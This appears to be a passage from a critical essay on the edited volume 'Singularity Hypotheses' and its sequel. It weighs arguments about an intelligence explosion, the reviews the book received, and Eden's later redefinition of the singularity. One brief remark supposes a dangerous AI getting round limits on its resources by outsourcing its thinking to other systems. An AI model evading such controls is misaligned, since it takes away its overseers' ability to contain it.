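In a few sentences, Vinge defines the singularity as the rise of superhuman intelligence through technology, and asks how much computation and software that would take and whether progress will get that far. This is a more useful question than whether growth will level off, because an S-curve could pass the necessary level before flattening. In that case, Modis would be right about the curve's shape but wrong about the singularity. But Vinge doesn't estimate the necessary level, and without an estimate nobody can tell whether fourteenfold growth would be enough.

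### Yudkowsky on Plebe and Perconti

Plebe and Perconti accept that intelligent machines are possible but expect research to slow as it advances, because each success reveals further problems. In their example, the discovery of cells in the brain's visual cortex that respond to lines at particular angles seemed a large step towards artificial sight, but later work showed that those cells do only a small and simple part of visual processing.

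They turn this into a formula. For each component of intelligence under study, they take the distance between a machine's performance and full performance, then add up the distances:

*D* = Σ (1 − *b*ₚ)

Here *b*ₚ is the machine's performance on component *p*, from 0 (useless) to 1 (fully intelligent). Performance on each component improves steadily, but some components also give rise to new ones, which start at zero. In one example, the number of components grows by a fifth every five years, reaching about 38 after a century. The new components outweigh the improvements, so *D* rises.

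*D* covers only the components of intelligence that researchers have begun to study, as Plebe and Perconti acknowledge, so it can rise without machines getting further from intelligence. If it summed over a fixed list of every component intelligence requires, each improvement would lower the total and nothing could raise it. Their curve therefore tracks the growth of the known task, which may well discourage researchers but is compatible with rapid progress.

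Yudkowsky does not raise this problem. He takes them to claim that each further gain in intelligence takes more effort, and argues that their paper ignores historical evidence against this. Evolution took far less time to get from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to modern people than from the first brains to *Australopithecus*. He also argues that feedback would set self-improving AI apart from earlier technology. In a nuclear reactor, if each neutron gives rise to 1.0006 others on average, the number of neutrons doubles after about 1,155 generations and keeps growing unless something absorbs them. Yudkowsky thinks AI that designs better AI would behave in the same way.

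The evolutionary argument only partly answers Plebe and Perconti's claim. They are describing how scientists discover what intelligence consists of, whereas natural selection produced intelligence without any such understanding. The point about feedback is much stronger, though he does not direct it at them in particular. Their formula has no term for machines that contribute to the research. They do discuss machines that design machines, but their main answer is that no artificial system had yet designed a new algorithm, which may have seemed safe to say in 2012 but is no longer true.

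Yudkowsky's reactor example also shows what he would have to prove. If each neutron gave rise to 0.9994 others instead of 1.0006, the reaction would die out after producing about 1,700 neutrons for each one at the start. Similarly, self-improvement explodes only if each gain leads to more than one further gain of the same size. He argues that history makes this likely, but he gives no estimate, and Plebe and Perconti had no space to ask for one.

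### Two earlier symposia

Eden later described the rebuttals as unique among similar volumes. But Hanson (1998) had already organised a written debate about the singularity online, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, fourteen years before the book's copyright date. Hanson thought that conversations about the idea ranged too widely and rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it critically. Eden later made a similar complaint. Hanson invited 34 people, including Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom, to comment on Vinge's concept, and thirteen did. Vinge then responded, and an open discussion followed on a mailing list for two weeks.

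The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* also published responses to Chalmers's essay, which the editors of *Singularity Hypotheses* had once expected to include in their book. A 2012 issue carried thirteen responses, and Chalmers replied in the same volume. Five of the respondents, including Hanson, also wrote for *Singularity Hypotheses*.

In both symposia, many commentators addressed a single text. Eden and his fellow editors instead attached commentaries to seventeen essays, so both sceptics and believers faced criticism. Eden's claim is therefore defensible if he meant books that print commentaries on their essays one by one, but not if he meant printing critics alongside the people they criticise. Unlike the essayists in *Singularity Hypotheses*, Vinge and Chalmers also had the chance to answer their critics.

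## What reviewers said and what Eden later revised

Between March 2013 and March 2016, the editors posted at least fourteen short reviews on the project's blog, *Singularity Hypotheses*. Five of the reviewers praised the printed responses. In *Review by Patrick Lin* (2013), Lin, who directed an ethics group at California Polytechnic State University, wrote that a critical response after each essay would "keep the discussion honest at each stop". Aubrey de Grey, a gerontologist, called the responses "highly valuable" and was impressed that the sceptics had a whole section "rather than just a token chapter". He also wrote, more accurately than Lin, that most chapters had a response.

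Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford, liked the pairing of articles and responses for a different reason. In *Review by Terry Winograd*, Winograd (2016) said it gave readers a way into the dialogue, but he found the arguments for and against a singularity less interesting than the fact that so many serious people cared about the topic. He recommended the book for its insight into their views of rationality and progress, and into their hopes and fears. This is generous, but the editors wanted to know whether the hypothesis was coherent and testable, and someone reading the book as Winograd suggests need not care who was right.

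Harold Linstone edited *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, the journal that had published Modis's 2006 critique of Kurzweil. He wrote in *Review by Hal Linstone* (2013) that Modis's essay and Kurzweil's reply showed the value of the format. The exchange brought out a real disagreement, but the two men also partly misread each other.

It is therefore also a good example of David Wood's complaint that the essays often show "well-intentioned writers speaking right past each other", apparently without grasping one another's main points. Wood (2013), who chaired the discussion group London Futurists, makes this complaint in the full text on the blog. In *Review by David Wood*, he welcomed the book as a sign that a rigorous field was about to emerge.

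The way the editors commissioned the book partly explains this. Most of the essayists wrote to the same deadline and could have seen little of each other's work beyond a few abstracts on the blog. Only the commentators had someone else's essay to respond to. A sceptic who wanted something to argue against had to choose a work already in print, and Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* was the obvious choice.

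Ted Goertzel (2013), a sociologist at Rutgers University, complained in *A Significant Advance in Singularity Scholarship* that many of the sceptics "demolish straw men". He wrote that they work to show that nobody can prove a singularity is coming, which no author in the volume disputes, and that they criticise Kurzweil's popular work instead of the more careful essays in the same book. Bringsjord and his co-authors had called belief in the singularity "fideistic", meaning that it rests on faith, but Goertzel thought the word fitted the sceptics better.

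In his review, which the editors copied from Amazon, Ted Goertzel does not mention that he is the father of Ben Goertzel, who co-wrote one of the essays in Part I. He is right about Modis, whose main target was Kurzweil, but the distinction between Kurzweil and the contributors is less clear than he makes it seem.

Schmidhuber's essay, for example, contains an argument much like Kurzweil's. According to its abstract, the intervals between the most notable events in 40,000 years of human history have shrunk exponentially and seem to converge on zero within the next few decades. Schmidhuber adds that computing power per euro grows by a factor of 100 to 1,000 each decade, doubling every twelve to eighteen months. He asks whether the historical pattern is only a by-product of how people remember the past, but an objection to projecting such trends forward still applies to him as much as to Kurzweil.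 Ted Goertzel concedes that the sceptics are most convincing on timing.

### What reviewers found missing

Linstone had "only one complaint", that the editors had neglected some of the most incisive writing on the subject. He named a paper by Christopher Magee and Tessaleno Devezas on how many singularities are near and how they will disrupt history. The editors must have considered the topic relevant, since the last of their central questions was whether there can be several singularities.

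De Grey asked whether the self-improvement that a singularity probably requires could be provably impossible, as solving the halting problem is. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. De Grey acknowledged that there might be too little to say about a similar limit on self-improvement.

Even if someone found such a proof, it might not settle much. Turing showed that no method can decide for every program whether it stops, but programmers can still show that many particular programs do. Similarly, a proof that no machine can always find an improvement to itself would leave open whether some machine could find enough of them to become far more intelligent than people. Sceptics would need a stronger result that limited how far any machine could improve itself.

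Marcin Miłkowski, a philosopher at the Polish Academy of Sciences, thought the volume clarified the concept of a singularity and showed that it was ambiguous. He called the book perhaps "the first necessary step" towards empirical models for examining whether singularity scenarios are plausible. Wood went further and wrote that the field was "not yet born", because there was too much dissent over fundamentals. Both men admired the book, but neither treated it as having produced the testable conjecture the editors wanted.

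### The source of the praise

Most of these reviews reached the public through people who wanted the book to do well. Two of them, by Grady Booch of IBM and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, appeared on the blog in March 2013, before Springer released even the electronic edition. When the hardcover came out, the editors asked readers to contact them "for reviews or marketing information". Short notices gathered like this are closer to endorsements than to reviews, so their agreement that the book is balanced is weak evidence that it is.

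Springer's page for the book reprints eight of the reviews. Its version of Wood's review uses an ellipsis to skip his comments that the field is not yet born and that the writers talk past each other, then goes on to his congratulations to the editors. Springer kept de Grey's remark about the missing topic but cut the criticism most damaging to a book of debates. To their credit, the editors had posted the whole passage on their own blog. Wood's criticism carries more weight than most of the praise because he wanted the book to succeed.

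Peter McCluskey reviewed the book on his own blog, *Bayesian Investor*, in a post titled *Singularity Hypotheses* (McCluskey, 2013). He found "papers of widely varying quality" and some fairly good discussions of what ethics to build into a machine. Several chapters struck him as cautious versions of LessWrong, and others as coming from a worldview totally foreign to it.

McCluskey spent most of the review on the essay by Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, which he found the most interesting. They argue that slow experiments would do little to hold back an intelligence explosion. Their evidence is that companies complain about the cost and shortage of research staff but not about the slowness of nature. McCluskey replied that complaining about nature does not speed it up, and that a company may gain status by hiring researchers even if they discover nothing.

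Loosemore and Goertzel also thought it would be a strange coincidence if science had reached the limit on experiments just as it ran out of clever people. McCluskey had a good answer, which was that this needn't be a coincidence. A sensible research organisation spends its next pound wherever it will help most, so if a lack of experiments were holding research back more than a lack of clever people, it would move money to experiments until the two held research back about equally.

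Suppose a project spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for experiments that cannot be sped up. A machine that did all the thinking instantly would only double the project's speed. McCluskey concluded that slow experiments were compatible with a thousandfold increase in intelligence over a century, but were an important obstacle to an explosion lasting days or weeks.

McCluskey was brisker with the others. Arel proposed limiting a dangerous AI's resources to make it safer, and McCluskey noted that Arel had not explained how to stop it from outsourcing its thinking to other systems. Arel also wanted educational programmes to reduce people's fear, and McCluskey asked why less fear would be desirable if the danger was real. Miller's essay discussed the incentives that investors create, but McCluskey doubted that small investors would know enough about an AI project to influence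 it.

McCluskey, who had no connection to the blog, does not mention the commentaries or any of the six essays in the part on scepticism. These were the two features that de Grey and the other invited reviewers had admired. McCluskey's review is short, though, and he may simply have written about what interested him.

### The second volume

On 18 May 2013, five weeks after the hardcover appeared, the editors called for contributions to a second volume, tentatively titled *The Technological Singularity: A Pragmatic Perspective*. They wanted essays on the consequences of a singularity and plausible pathways to it, and particularly welcomed economic, business, historical, social, political and psychological theories. They referred in the call to "the upcoming technological singularity", whereas in 2010 they had asked whether there would be one.

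The book came out in the Frontiers Collection in 2017 as *The Technological Singularity: Managing the Journey*. Victor Callaghan, James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Stuart Armstrong edited it in place of the original four editors. Miller and Yampolskiy had written essays for the first volume. Callaghan was a computer scientist at Essex, where Eden had taught, and sat with him on the board of the Sapience Project, the think tank that published Eden's 2016 report.

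The new editors dropped the printed commentaries and had no section for sceptics, judging by the table of contents in Schweitzer Online's bookseller listing for *The Technological Singularity*. The three parts cover the risks and possible responses, the management of the "journey", and reflections on it. Two chapter titles suggest doubts or limits. Yampolskiy and Andrew Majot wrote about diminishing returns in self-improving AI, which is close to the subject de Grey had missed, and Kent Peacock wrote about energy and complexity. G. R. Mayforth, reviewing the book for *Computing Reviews*, nevertheless praised the editors for presenting "all sides of the AGI issue".

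The book met the call's request for other disciplines only in part. David Koepsell, who had called the first volume "must reading" on the blog, wrote about whether anyone could patent the singularity, and Graham Clarke took a psychoanalytical approach. No title is plainly about history or politics. AI safety gets much more space, with a two-chapter survey by Yampolskiy and Kaj Sotala, a research agenda for aligning machines with human interests by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, and a chapter on risk analysis. This change of subject may be why the commentaries were dropped, since critics can dispute whether a singularity will happen but have much less to say about how best to manage one.

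### Eden's third condition

In his 2016 report, Eden required three things of a technological singularity: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. The overview's definition had included only the first two. He writes in a footnote that the editors left superintelligence out of the earlier definition because they took it to be implied. Both of their scenarios ended in a superintelligence, whether artificial or posthuman.

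Adding the third condition changes the definition more than the footnote suggests. The industrial revolution would meet the first two conditions, because economic growth sped up and human history took a new direction, but it would fail the third because it did not involve any mind more intelligent than a human one. The new condition also answers the editors' question about past singularities, since no superintelligence had existed. The earlier events that Chaisson calls singularities in "A Singular Universe of Many Singularities" would not count under the new definition.

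Eden also has some trouble keeping the three conditions apart, and he uses "discontinuity" in two senses. He compares the arrival of superintelligence to the event horizon of a black hole, meaning that nobody can predict what lies beyond it. If that is the discontinuity, superintelligence always brings it about, and nobody could accept superintelligence while rejecting discontinuity. Yet Eden says that Chaisson does this. Chaisson's objection is about the next leap's place in history, not whether anyone could predict its results.

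He had practical reasons to be more explicit in 2016. He was writing for policy makers, and he recounts that an American think tank had called Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk "fear-mongering luddites". He thought that critics kept attacking the plots of films such as *Terminator*, in which machines hate people, while serious authors worried about machines that were indifferent to people. By naming superintelligence, he told readers what those authors had in common. By then he was also describing the volume as the first peer-reviewed collection on superintelligence, although the word does not appear in its title.

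Eden calls the rebuttals crucial but discusses none of them in the report. When he discusses the critics in the book, he cites the essays by Chaisson, Proudfoot, and Bringsjord and his co-authors instead. The omission weakens his claim a little, because a report on lessons learned was the natural place to say what the rebuttals had taught him.

His last conclusion is that the debate "has barely begun". In 2012 he and his colleagues had expected research on the singularity to keep growing, perhaps at an accelerating rate. Four years later he thought that prominent scientists had helped by calling for more research, but that sensational headlines had then muddled the debate. He left open whether anyone can control AI, whether artificial or enhanced human intelligence will come first, and whether anyone can prove that AI systems are becoming more intelligent. The editors had asked a question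 close to the third in 2010, but their list did not include the question of control, which Eden now put first.

Eden has not applied the revision to the book itself. In May 2026, his page for the volume still had the editors' old description of the essays, in which they promised a falsifiable conjecture. Five unsigned lines of praise appeared above it, all adapted from reviews on the blog. The first was the title of Ted Goertzel's review.
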